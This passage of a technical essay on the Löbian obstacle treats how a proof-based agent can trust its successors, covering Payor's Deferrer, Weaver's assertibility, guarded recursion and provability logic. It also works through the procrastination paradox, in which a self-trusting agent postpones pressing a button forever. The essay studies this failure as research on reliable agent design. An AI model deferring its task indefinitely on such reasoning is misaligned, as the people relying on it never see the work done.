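Good*(X) ⟺ X says yes to chocolate, and □Good*(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

In the old definition successors had to be good, and here they have to be provably good in the same new sense. Because Good* refers to itself only inside □, Gödel's technique for self-reference can construct it directly, without the finite chains. Payor's program, which we can call the Deferrer, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T ⊢ Good*(Y). Substituting the Deferrer into the definition gives

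Good*(Deferrer) ⟺ the Deferrer says yes, and □Good*(Y) for every Y such that □Good*(Y).

The right-hand side is trivially true, and T proves it, so the Deferrer accepts itself. If T is sound, the Deferrer is also good in the original sense. Let S be the set of all programs with Good*. Each program in S outputs yes, and any program Y that it accepts satisfies □Good*(Y), so by soundness Y is in S. Therefore S ⊆ Φ(S).

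According to Payor, the Prover looks for a single fixed-length proof that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy, while the Deferrer only has to show that whenever a successor appears, some proof about that successor will exist. Payor says someone called Giles proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

The definition still excludes some good programs. Payor's example accepts Y when T proves that a proof of Good*(Y) exists, that is, when T ⊢ □Good*(Y). For the Deferrer to accept this program, T would have to prove □□Good*(Y) → □Good*(Y) for every Y. If Y is the Abstainer, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, and Löb's theorem would then give T ⊢ □⊥. So T would prove that it is inconsistent, which a sound theory cannot do. The κ-Prover accepts this program, since a proof in T_κ can use the trust axioms any number of times while κ > 0.

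Payor also argues that the Deferrer accepts the Prover and every program that T proves good. This holds if T can confirm each acceptance, as it can when programs accept successors by finding proofs. It fails if programs may also act on the oracle's report that no proof exists. T proves that Outer, the program that separated the two 2017 rules, is good. But Outer accepts Inner, which outputs yes exactly when Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Good*(Outer) would require T to prove its own consistency. The Deferrer therefore rejects Outer, and it rejects the Prover because the Prover accepts Outer.

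The equation for Good has many solutions, but a reader of the post pointed out that all solutions of the equation for Good* are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem. Suppose G and H both satisfy the equation for Good*, and let E be the statement that G and H hold of the same programs. If E is provable, then □G(Y) and □H(Y) agree for every Y, so the right-hand sides of the two equations are the same and E is true. T therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

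This uniqueness has a consequence for Wei Dai's rule. Let g(Y) be the condition that the Subsetter must prove before accepting Y: Y says yes, and the Subsetter accepts every program that Y accepts. The Subsetter accepts Z exactly when □g(Z). So g(Y) holds exactly when Y says yes and □g(Z) holds for every Z that Y accepts, which is Payor's equation. By uniqueness, g and Good* are equivalent, so the Deferrer accepts exactly the same successors as the 2017 Subsetter.

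Payor calls the repair brittle and specific to the problem. It works because there was a place to add a layer of □ just before another search for proofs, and an agent in a messier setting might not have one.

### Proofs the agent has not seen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more from a repair than an endless line of approved successors. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, restates their other requirements as puzzles about a machine M that may perform some action once it has established a sentence A:

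- *Naturalistic trust.* M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M should be able to act on the report. As things stand, M learns only □A and has to check the whole proof itself.
- *Reflective trust.* M finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is astronomically long. M should be able to act without writing it out.
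- *Reflective coherence.* M proves that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable. It should be able to conclude that A(n) holds for every n.

Weaver shows that no consistent theory T of the usual kind has reflective coherence. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that every instance of A(n) is provable in T. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check shows this, and if it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. With reflective coherence, T would then prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, which means it would prove its own consistency.

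Weaver instead leaves M's conclusions weak and lets it act on them anyway. He adds a predicate to the theory, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The theory includes a principle called capture, by which A implies that A is assertible, but omits the reverse principle, release. Adopting release would mean declaring all justifications valid, including those that had themselves used release. The theory also omits the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. It proves that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because without release the theory cannot then prove that it is consistent.

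M then follows the box rule, which lets it act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. If the assistant reports a proof of A, then A is assertible, and M may act. The theory also proves that if every A(n) is assertible, then so is "A(n) holds for every n", which is what M needs from reflective coherence. The rule also covers a puzzle that Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, in which M has proved "A, or A is provable" but can't prove either half. M may still act, because A is assertible in both cases. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical axioms are true, the theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on. Consistent axioms would not be enough, because starting from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

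The box rule helps M with individual sentences, but to hand over control, M must trust every judgement its successor may make. Weaver's safe option is to let the second machine think but not act. To let it act, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The first machine needs its goal to be assertible κ₁ times over, the second κ₂ times over, and so on. Reasoning about the second machine's proofs adds one layer of assertibility, which gives the first machine κ₂ + 1 layers, the κ₁ it needs. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever like this, and Weaver calls the construction nonstandard. *Vingean Reflection* explains that the box rule alone isn't enough because an agent watching a copy of itself can prove that the copy has a proof of safety under some number of boxes, but can't prove how many.

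The following table shows how far each repair meets the requirements.

| Repair | Endless line of successors | Naturalistic and reflective trust | Reflective coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₇, T₆, T₅, … | no | for weaker theories only | for weaker theories only |
| Fallenstein's sequence | yes, for goals that a mechanical check can refute | for the next theory and such statements only | for the next theory and such statements only |
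| Parametric polymorphism | yes | if κ > 0, with κ reduced by one | if κ > 0, with κ reduced by one |
| Payor's definition | yes | no | no |
| Weaver's assertibility | only with the constants κᵢ | yes, as permission to act | yes, as permission to act |

Payor's definition scores badly because it changes only the test for successors. The Deferrer reasons in ordinary Peano arithmetic, so it still learns nothing from an assistant's report that it has proved A.

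### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that drop one of the assumptions Löb's theorem depends on. Philosophers and game theorists often model knowledge and belief with logics that have the same rules as provability, reading □A as "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". Ahrenbach shows that several standard ones, including S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, become contradictory once an agent can consider self-referring sentences, and argues that any human-like agent can. The proposed logics drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Instead, they limit belief: in the stronger logic an agent believes A only if it doesn't also believe that it fails to know A, and in the weaker one only if it doesn't know that it fails to know A.

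Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which looks like the self-trust that the Prover lacked. They also keep necessitation, here meaning that an agent knows everything the logic proves. These two principles conflict even without positive introspection when applied to a sentence D defined as "I do not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. Hence the agent does not know D.
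2. That is what D says, so the logic has proved D.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows D, which contradicts step 1.

Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's models show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the new axioms on their own, but no such model can contain a sentence like D. The argument doesn't apply to belief, because the logics allow false beliefs. For the same reason, a parent can't conclude that something is true just because its successor believes it.

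An agent that works by formal proof couldn't adopt this remedy in any case. If T proves A, checking the proof is a finite computation, and T can prove the result of that computation. Positive introspection is therefore a property of proof systems that a designer cannot remove.

### Where coinduction meets the obstacle

Coinduction defines Good, and its proof rule is available inside T. When the rule can't be applied there, it is because T can't prove the premise S ⊆ Φ(S). T can prove the premise for the Copier, because the Copier's test compares code and doesn't involve proofs. The same is true of a finite catalogue of programs that accept only one another, and of the infinite series V₀, V₁, V₂, … in which only the version number changes. The Prover accepts all of these, and coinduction provides the form of the proofs it needs.

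If a program accepts successors because of proofs in T, the premise depends on those proofs being right, and a better choice of S can't change that. Such a program is good only if T is consistent, so any proof in T that the program is good would also prove T's consistency. Parametric polymorphism and Payor's definition both avoid this problem by having the agent prove a different property. Both then need an argument outside the agent's own theory, either coinductive or by induction on steps, to show that programs with that property are good.

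A designer can make that argument because the designer isn't limited to T. Someone who accepts that Peano arithmetic is sound can prove that the Deferrer is good. That one proof implies that every program in any line starting from the Deferrer is also good, although none of the proofs in T that those programs act on establishes this.

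## Guarded recursion and what it shares with provability

The plain definition of Good has many solutions, and coinduction deals with this by choosing the greatest. Guarded recursion changes the definition instead, so that there is only one solution. A definition may mention itself only behind the later modality ▷, where ▷A means that A holds one step from now. If each handover counts as a step, the guarded definition for the chocolate problem is

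Good▷(X) ⟺ X says yes to chocolate, and ▷Good▷(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

James Payor's Good* has the same form, with □ in place of ▷. The two symbols obey such similar laws that one might hope to use ▷ where Löb's theorem causes problems for □.

### Propositions that hold for a number of steps

Hiroshi Nakano introduced the modality in 2000, in a type system for recursive programs. Other researchers used it to reason about programming languages, under names such as "approximation modality" and "next-step modality", before "later" became the usual name. In *First Steps in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory* (2012), Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues interpreted it in a mathematical universe called the topos of trees. Each object there has a version for every stage 1, 2, 3, …, and the version at stage n describes what one can learn about the object with n steps left. For example, the version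 of an endless stream of numbers at stage n is its first n numbers.

A proposition in this model is the set of stages at which it still holds. If it holds at one stage, it also holds at every smaller one, because having fewer steps leaves less chance of finding a fault. A proposition is true outright if it holds at every stage. Three rules are enough for what follows:

- ▷A holds at stage 1, whatever A is.
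- ▷A holds at stage n + 1 exactly when A holds at stage n.
- A → B holds at stage n when, at every stage up to n, B holds if A does.

"Later" means a smaller stage number, since the number counts the steps that remain. So A → ▷A always holds. The converse can fail because ▷⊥ holds at stage 1, but ⊥ holds at no stage.

The guarded Löb rule says that if ▷A → A is true, then A is true. The proof is by induction on stages:

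1. ▷A holds at stage 1, so A does too.
2. If A holds at stage n, then ▷A holds at stage n + 1, so A holds there too.

Stopping the induction at any stage proves the stronger statement (▷A → A) → A. The rule lets one assume A while proving A, as long as one uses the assumption only after a step has passed.

### Proving the Copier good

The Copier says yes and accepts only itself, so its guarded definition reduces to

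Good▷(Copier) ⟺ ▷Good▷(Copier).

Read from right to left, this is the premise of the guarded Löb rule, so the Copier is Good▷. The plain definition reduced to "the Copier is good if and only if the Copier is good", which doesn't determine whether the Copier is good.

Good▷ also picks out the right programs. At stage 1 it is Φ(All), the set of all programs that output yes. At stage n + 1 it contains the programs that output yes and accept only members of the stage-n set. The set at stage n is therefore Φⁿ(All), and a program is in Good▷ at every stage exactly when it is never struck out. For the chocolate goal, those programs are the members of νΦ.

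Basold extends the topos of trees to many other logics, including one for probabilistic systems, and proves a general version of this correspondence. The stages can also be indexed by ordinals. This matters for the availability goal Ψ, which required a program to accept at least one suitable successor, because a guarded version of Ψ with only whole-number stages would admit the Launcher, just as finite chains did.

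Basold also derives the ordinary coinduction rule from the rules for ▷. To derive it for the chocolate goal, suppose S ⊆ Φ(S), and let A be the statement that every member of S is Good▷.

1. Assume ▷A, and let X be any member of S.
2. X says yes and accepts only members of S. By ▷A, each of these is Good▷ one step later.
3. So X is Good▷. Since X was any member of S, this proves A.
4. Hence ▷A → A, and the guarded Löb rule gives A.

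Working with ▷ directly avoids having to guess S. Suppose that Tick and Tock both say yes and each accepts only the other. To prove Tick Good▷, assume ▷Good▷(Tick). Tock is then Good▷, because it says yes and the only program it accepts is Good▷ one step later. Since A → ▷A always holds, we have ▷Good▷(Tock), which makes Tick Good▷. The proof brought in Tock only when it was needed.

Basold compares this with cyclic proofs, which may loop back to an earlier goal. Cyclic proofs are also easy to write, but checking one usually involves a condition on the whole proof. A proof that uses ▷ can be checked by checking each step separately, which would suit an agent that has to check proofs that come with candidate successors.

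Birkedal and colleagues apply the rule similarly to running programs. They define a claim that a program never causes an error and that, if it finishes, its result satisfies a condition Q. Each step of execution uses up one stage. If a program's state leads straight back to itself, the guarded Löb rule proves this claim for every Q, including conditions that no result could satisfy. The claim is true because the program never finishes. The example also shows a limit of counting stages, which can express that no fault has occurred yet but not that something will eventually happen.

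### One solution instead of many

The argument that Payor's Good* is unique also works with ▷ in place of □, so the equation for Good▷ has only one solution. Birkedal and colleagues prove a general form of this result inside the topos of trees.

For a single proposition, the solution has a formula. *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) proves that if r appears in F(r) only behind the modality, the solution of r ⟺ F(r) is F(⊤), obtained by replacing r with ⊤, a statement that is always true. For the Copier this gives ▷⊤, which holds at every stage.

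Guarding can also give a solution to a definition that had none. One example defines a program as contrary if it says yes and accepts only programs that are not contrary. Let c be the statement that the Copier is contrary. The guarded version is c ⟺ ▷¬c, and its solution is ▷¬⊤, or ▷⊥, which holds only at stage 1. So c does not hold outright, but its negation, "the Copier is not contrary", holds at no stage. A designer who guards a confused goal with ▷ will get a consistent definition, but it may not be useful.

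When a definition has only one solution, its least and greatest fixed points coincide. In provability logic, also called Löb's logic, definitions guarded by □ have only one solution. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in the 1970s that these definitions have explicit solutions. Albert Visser's *Löb's Logic Meets the μ-Calculus* (2005) generalises their theorem. It also proves that one can translate Löb's logic into the modal μ-calculus and back without loss. The μ-calculus adds the operators μ and ν to modal logic. Alberucci and Facchini credit Visser and Johan van Benthem with showing that when one adds these operators to Löb's logic, every formula that uses them is equivalent to one that doesn't.

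This is consistent with the chocolate problem, where μΦ excludes the Copier and νΦ includes it, because those two sets differ only on programs that have an endless line of successors. In the standard models of Löb's logic, every chain of steps ends, so the two sets can't differ. The stage model also cuts every line of successors short, and it counts whatever lies beyond the cut as satisfied, because ▷A always holds at stage 1. This convention makes the one solution of the guarded definition correspond to νΦ rather than μΦ.

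### Comparing ▷ with □

In provability logic, Löb's theorem takes the form □(□A → A) → □A. The version for ▷ is (▷A → A) → A, which has no modality around the premise or the conclusion. Visser and Litak trace the difference to one principle, A → □A, which they call Strength. Given Strength, the ordinary version implies the stronger one:

1. Assume □A → A.
2. By Strength, □(□A → A).
3. By Löb's theorem, □A.
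4. By the assumption in step 1, A.

They also prove the converse, that the stronger version implies Strength.

Peano arithmetic can't have this principle for its own proofs. If A is ⊥, the stronger version becomes (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which means ¬¬□⊥. In ordinary logic a double negation cancels, leaving □⊥, so the theory would prove its own inconsistency. The stage model avoids this because its logic is intuitionistic, which means it lacks the law "A or not A" and double negations needn't cancel. In this model, ¬¬▷⊥ holds at every stage, but ▷⊥ holds only at the first.

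| | Later, ▷ | Provable in Peano arithmetic, □ |
|---|---|---|
| Löb rule | yes | yes |
| Guarded definitions have one solution | yes | yes, up to provable equivalence |
| If A is a theorem, so is the modal version | yes | yes |
| A implies the modal version | always | no; Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove it |
| "A or B" under the modality gives one of them under the modality | yes | no; a theory can prove "A or not A" without proving either |
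| "A or not A" | can fail | always holds |
| Meaning of the modal version | A holds after a delay | a proof of A exists |

The last row matters most for an agent. ▷A is A with one fewer step to check, whereas □A means that A is provable, and an agent can accept that while doubting that the proof system is sound.

Some theories do prove A → □A for every sentence A, where □A means that the theory itself proves A. Visser introduced one in 1982, called HA*, by extending Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of Peano arithmetic. Visser and Litak say that HA* is perhaps not philosophically convincing but is useful for proving results about other theories. Jetze Zoethout and Visser later constructed a related theory whose provability obeys exactly the laws that follow from this strong form of Löb's theorem, so those laws alone don't determine whether □ means delay or provability. Neither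 theory helps the Prover, which needs the converse, □A → A.

### Whether ▷ removes the Löbian obstacle

Suppose we give an agent the guarded definition and let it act on proofs as before. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the rules for ▷, with intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain ▷. The Guarded Prover says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T ⊢ Good▷(Y). To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof in T that, for every Y,

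□Good▷(Y) → ▷Good▷(Y).

In words, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good one step later. The guarded Löb rule lets us assume ▷Good▷(Guarded Prover), but this doesn't help because the assumption gives us the implication only one step from now, and we need it now.

In fact, T cannot prove the implication. Let Y be the Abstainer, which refuses chocolate, so that Good▷(Abstainer) is equivalent to ⊥. The implication becomes

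□⊥ → ▷⊥.

Whether T proves a contradiction is a fact of arithmetic and doesn't depend on the stage. At stage 2, ▷⊥ is false, so the implication holds there exactly when T is consistent. The rules for ▷ are sound over any model of Peano arithmetic, even with only two stages. So if T proved the implication, T's consistency would hold in every model of Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic would prove it. T would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

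So ▷ makes the circular definition safe to write down, but it gives the agent no reason to believe its own proofs. It does reduce how much the agent has to believe, since ▷A is weaker than A. We can consistently add this smaller amount of trust as an axiom. Let T′ be T together with all axioms of the form

if T′ proves A, then ▷A.

This is in effect parametric polymorphism, where the stage plays the role of the unspecified number κ. T′ is consistent by the same induction.

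A Guarded Prover that uses T′ accepts itself, since the new axioms supply the implication it was missing. The axiom that links □ to ▷ overcomes the obstacle, and the proof doesn't use the guarded Löb rule. The argument for that axiom again comes from outside the agent's theory, and T′ can't rule out ▷⊥, the possibility that no steps remain. Payor's definition doesn't need this link, because it uses □ both as the guard and as the agent's test.

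### Löb's theorem as a fact about programs

The obstacle also has a version about running code. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, prove the theorem in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. They use the correspondence between proofs and programs, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a terminating program of that type. □X becomes the type of source code for programs of type X. A program of type □X → X is an interpreter, which takes such source code and returns the value it would produce. Löb's theorem becomes the claim that if a language contains a program of type □X → X, it also contains a program of type X.

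The proof uses a quine, a program that has access to its own source code. At the level of types, the quine is a type H equivalent to □H → X.

1. Given source code for a program of type H, one can apply that program to its own source code. This gives source code for a program of type X.
2. Running f on this code gives a value of type X. Steps 1 and 2 together make a program h of type □H → X, which is equivalent to H.
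3. Applying h to its own source code gives a value of type X.

Gross and colleagues do this with three sets of assumptions. The smallest version, twelve lines long, takes Löb's theorem as a primitive of the language, and they check that the language remains consistent by interpreting it in Agda. The second, about a hundred lines long, assumes that quines exist and proves the theorem from them. The third builds the quine from an operation that turns code into a quotation of itself. This quine is a template with a hole for a template with a hole, and so on, which seems to require an infinite type. They solve this by packing the template together with a description of its hole, so the outer type no longer has to mention the hole.

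If a language of this kind, in which every program terminates, had an interpreter for every type, we could take X to be ⊥, the type with no values. Löb's theorem would then produce a program of type ⊥, which is impossible. So the language can't contain its own interpreter. Gross and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, a self-interpreter that Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg wrote for the language Fω. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its representation of programs has no separate syntax for types.

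The absence of A → □A also has a simple meaning for programs. A function of this type would take any value and return source code for it, but a running program can't in general recover source code from a value it has received. Kavvos, in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*, uses □ to mark the data that a program may inspect as code, and everything else is available only as a value. The Copier's test compares source texts, so it needs data marked with □. The guarded Löb rule, read as a program, is a form of recursion that gives a program its own result one step later, without giving it access to any code.

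To accept Y on the basis of a proof, a Prover written in such a language must go from □Good(Y) to Good(Y), which requires an interpreter. The language can't provide one that works for every type, but a richer language such as Agda can interpret the whole of the smaller language and so prove it consistent. An agent that reasons in Agda could therefore trust a successor that reasons in the smaller language, but that successor could not trust a copy of itself on the same grounds. This is the same sequence of weaker and weaker theories as before, with interpreters in place of axioms.

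## Goals that must eventually be met

The chocolate goal is a safety goal, which requires that something bad, here a refusal, never happens. A liveness goal requires that something good eventually happens, for example that "some successor eventually delivers the report". No finite part of an endless line of successors can show that a liveness goal has failed.

### Leaving it to the next agent

Picture an endless line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on, each with a button. An agent succeeds if it or any later agent presses the button. Let A(i) mean that agent i presses, and B(i) that agent i succeeds. Then

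B(i) ⟺ A(i) or B(i + 1).

If nobody ever presses, the equation becomes B(i) ⟺ B(i + 1), which has two solutions. Every agent succeeds in the greatest solution, although none presses, and no agent succeeds in the least. The least solution always makes B(i) true exactly when agent i, or an agent finitely many steps after it, presses, which is what the goal was supposed to mean. The two solutions can differ only after the last press. If agent 5 is the last to press, every solution makes B(0) to B(5) true, but B(6) and all later values may be all true or all false.

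For a goal that must eventually be met, the coinduction rule gives the wrong answer because it gives the greatest solution. Let S be the set of all agents. Each agent in S either presses or leaves the task to another agent in S, so S passes the check whatever the agents do, even if none of them ever presses.

The chocolate problem has a version of this. Suppose a program may put off the chocolate as long as every line of its successors reaches a program that says yes. Define

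Θ(S) = the set of programs that say yes to chocolate, or that accept at least one program and accept only members of S.

Assume also that any program that answers no always hands over to one of the programs it accepts. The Procrastinator answers no to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself. Since {Procrastinator} ⊆ Θ({Procrastinator}), the Procrastinator belongs to νΘ. The argument that kept the Copier out of μΦ also keeps the Procrastinator out of μΘ. The two programs differ only in their answer to chocolate, but the greatest fixed point is right for the Copier's goal and wrong for the Procrastinator's.

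Guarding the definition gives it only one solution, but for "eventually" that solution is wrong because it still counts the Procrastinator as qualifying. With ▷ in front of the clause about successors, the Procrastinator qualifies if and only if it qualifies one step later, and the guarded Löb rule then proves that it qualifies. James Payor's method, which uses □ as the guard, has the same result. Peano arithmetic proves the statement "the Procrastinator qualifies if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it qualifies", so by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic also proves that the Procrastinator qualifies.

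### Trusting a successor to press

Alignment researchers call this problem the procrastination paradox. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, a single agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press, or do nothing and face the same choice again with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that waiting is fine. Either way someone will press, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses.

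Their design with a suggester and a default action makes this precise. Let the default be to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. The agent waits only if the suggester proves that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing. Suppose the agent's theory trusts its own proofs.

1. If the agent presses at the next step, that action is worth 1.
2. If it waits at the next step, it will have a proof that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing. Since the theory trusts its own proofs, this is true, and the action is worth at least 1.
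3. In both cases, waiting now is worth at least as much as pressing now.

This is the proof that the suggester needs, so the agent waits.

A theory that trusts all its own proofs is inconsistent, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the paradox doesn't depend on this inconsistency, because the informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. If the agent uses ZFC instead, step 2 fails because of the Löbian obstacle, so the suggester has no proof and the agent presses the button. They therefore see the obstacle as how ZFC avoids the paradox, and warn that a good solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

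Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem that shows how easily this can happen. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be an infinite sequence of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, and suppose each proves the next one sound, meaning that for every sentence A, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". Then no theory in the sequence is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

The button example gives a proof. Let agent n press the button unless Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent presses it. Gödel's technique for self-reference makes this definition legitimate if arithmetic can describe the series, which it can for any series a program could generate. Let B(n) again mean that agent n or a later agent presses the button.

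1. Tₙ proves B(n). If agent n presses, B(n) is true. If it doesn't, then Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 1), and because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, B(n + 1) is true, which implies B(n).
2. Step 1 holds for every n, so Tₙ₊₁ really does prove B(n + 1). Agent n therefore doesn't press.
3. So no agent presses, and every theory in the series proves something false.

The theories may still be consistent, in which case they have models, which are structures where all their axioms hold. But every such model is nonstandard, meaning it contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. For each ordinary number n, Peano arithmetic can prove that agent n doesn't press. The agent that presses in these models therefore has one of the extra numbers, so it comes after every agent that could ever get a turn.

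The theorem applies to the series that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built to get around the Löbian obstacle. *Vingean Reflection* calls this series Marcello's Waterfall and notes that an agent using it will put off its goal forever because it trusts its successors. The sound series that Fallenstein built with Paul Christiano avoids this problem because its trust covers only statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", and "some later agent presses" does not have that form. Parametric polymorphism avoids it too, since each time an agent relies on trust, it uses up one of the κ steps.

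### The same paradox with probabilities

The paradox can arise without formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, fails in almost the same way. The failure is easiest to follow with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

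Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses. If bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, agent i must press, since otherwise it would risk failure. If bᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, pressing gains nothing, so agent i may press or not.

Suppose some bᵢ is below 1. Since bᵢ₊₁ can't be larger than bᵢ, it is below 1 too. Agent i then presses for certain, which makes bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ equals 1. But then no agent is obliged to press, and the oracle can consistently report that a press is certain even if no agent ever presses. These answers correspond to the greatest solution of the original equation.

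### Is the infinite line to blame?

A commenter in one forum discussion replied that the paradox is just a recursion without a base case. The agent's argument shows that the conclusion holds for each agent if it holds for the next one, but never proves it directly for any agent. The commenter proposed a well-founded order on the agents, one in which no sequence can descend forever. A finite universe would supply such an order, or the first agent could build one into its successors. A reader of *Vingean Reflection* likewise wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent has done the checking itself instead of passing it on.

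Another commenter doubted that endless postponement was a practical worry, since no real line of agents is infinite. A last agent does remove the ambiguity. If agent N has no successor, then B(N) ⟺ A(N), and one can work backwards to a single solution. But real agents seldom know which handover will be the last, and an agent that always finds a reason to postpone the task fails whenever the line stops. The paradox also matters as a test of reasoning. People see immediately that some agent has to press the button, and a designer has little reason to trust a system that proves the button will be pressed when no agent ever presses it.

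### A budget of three delays

Program verifiers have long dealt with the same problem when they prove that a loop finishes. They give each state of the program a rank, show that every step lowers it, and choose ranks that can't fall forever. (Agents that maximise expected value have another option, discounting, which makes later success worth less.)

For the chocolate programs, let the rank be the number of delays left. Delay-0 says yes to chocolate. Every other Delay program says no and accepts exactly the Delay programs with smaller numbers. We can build μΘ from the bottom by starting with the empty set and applying Θ repeatedly:

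| Program | Says yes to chocolate | Accepts | Enters in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-0 | yes | no one | 1 |
| Delay-1 | no | Delay-0 | 2 |
| Delay-2 | no | Delay-0, Delay-1 | 3 |
| Delay-3 | no | Delay-0, Delay-1, Delay-2 | 4 |
| Procrastinator | no | itself | never |

A line that starts with Delay-3 can delay at most three times. It may pass through Delay-2 and Delay-1 before it reaches Delay-0, or it may skip ahead.

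In general, let S be a set of programs with ranks in a well-founded order. If every member of S either outputs yes, or accepts at least one program and accepts only members of S with ranks lower than its own, then S ⊆ μΘ.

*Proof.* Suppose that some members of S are outside μΘ, and let X be one with the lowest rank. Every program that outputs yes is in μΘ, so X outputs no. X therefore accepts at least one program, and every program it accepts is in S and has a lower rank than X. By the choice of X, all those programs are in μΘ. Hence X is in Θ(μΘ) = μΘ, a contradiction.

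Whole numbers aren't always enough as ranks. Suppose the Chooser says no and accepts Delay-n for every n. Whichever program takes over, the line reaches a yes after finitely many handovers, but no whole number is greater than the ranks of all the possible successors. The ordinal ω is greater than all of them, so the Chooser can have rank ω. It enters μΘ only in the first round after all the finite ones, just as the Launcher left νΨ only after all the finite rounds of striking out. With ordinals, the rule covers every program in μΘ, because the round in which a program enters can serve as its rank.

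The increasingly weak theories T₇, T₆, T₅, … also counted down, which was a defect because the agent was supposed to keep improving. The countdown here limits only the delays. Once a program has output yes, the line of successors can continue indefinitely.

A fixed budget also turns the liveness goal into a safety goal. If the goal is "say yes within three handovers", any failure is visible once the line's fourth program says no. *Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher et al., 2021) makes the same point about ordinary programs. "This program terminates" is a liveness property, but "this program terminates within n steps" is a safety property, because the first n steps show whether it holds. A designer who can fix a budget can therefore return to coinduction, or to Fallenstein's sound series of theories, but must choose the budget before knowing how long the task will take. A rank of ω is more flexible,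 since the first agent can look at the task and then choose any finite budget for its successor.

A budget works only if the successors follow it. Suppose each program passes a counter to the next. A program may not output no when its counter is zero, and any counter it passes on must be lower than its own. Both requirements are safety conditions on the whole line of programs, so we can prove by coinduction that every successor meets them. Since the counters can't decrease forever, some program must eventually output yes.

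### Success again and again

Meeting a goal once may not be enough. A web server should answer requests for as long as it runs, and a designer might want a line of successor agents to keep returning to its task. This goal combines "always" with "eventually", since it must always be true that the agents will eventually return to the task. Defining it requires a least fixed point nested inside a greatest fixed point.

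For two sets of programs S and R, let Ω(S, R) contain every program that accepts at least one program and also meets one of these conditions:

- it says yes to chocolate and accepts only members of S;
- it says no to chocolate and accepts only members of R.

The goal is then νS. μR. Ω(S, R). For a fixed S, the inner least fixed point, over R, contains the programs whose lines of successors always reach a yes after finitely many noes, at which point only members of S are accepted. The outer greatest fixed point, over S, requires those successors to meet the same condition, and so on without end.

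A proof combines the two earlier methods by finding an invariant set S and giving its members ranks that fall whenever a program outputs no. A yes may reset the rank to any value. For example, a modified Delay-0 could output yes and accept Delay-3, which allows three more delays. If the line uses every delay it can, its ranks run 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and so on, with one yes in every four programs. The Procrastinator fails because its rank would have to fall at every handover, but its code stays the same, so its rank does too.

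The order of the operators matters. With μ on the outside, the formula μR. νS. Ω(S, R) allows only finitely many noes in the whole line, so from some point on every program's answer is yes. The line with the renewable budget does not satisfy this formula.

Ioannidis, Zakowski and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification*, give the example of a four-line scheduler that repeatedly moves the thread (a running task) at the front of a queue to the back. The goal is to prove that any given thread x reaches the front again and again. The number of threads ahead of x serves as a rank. In the queue [a, b, x], the rank falls from 2 to 1 to 0, then returns to 2 when x has had its turn and moves to the back. Ioannidis and colleagues use the example to show that proving this directly is laborious, because it requires nesting an induction on the length of the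 queue inside a coinduction on the endless run.

The definition of "in every next state" also requires that a next state exist. Without this, a program that had stopped making progress would satisfy any claim about its next state. Similarly, Θ and Ω require at least one accepted successor, because otherwise a program that refused both chocolate and every successor would count as certain to say yes eventually.

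### From finite stages to ordinal stages

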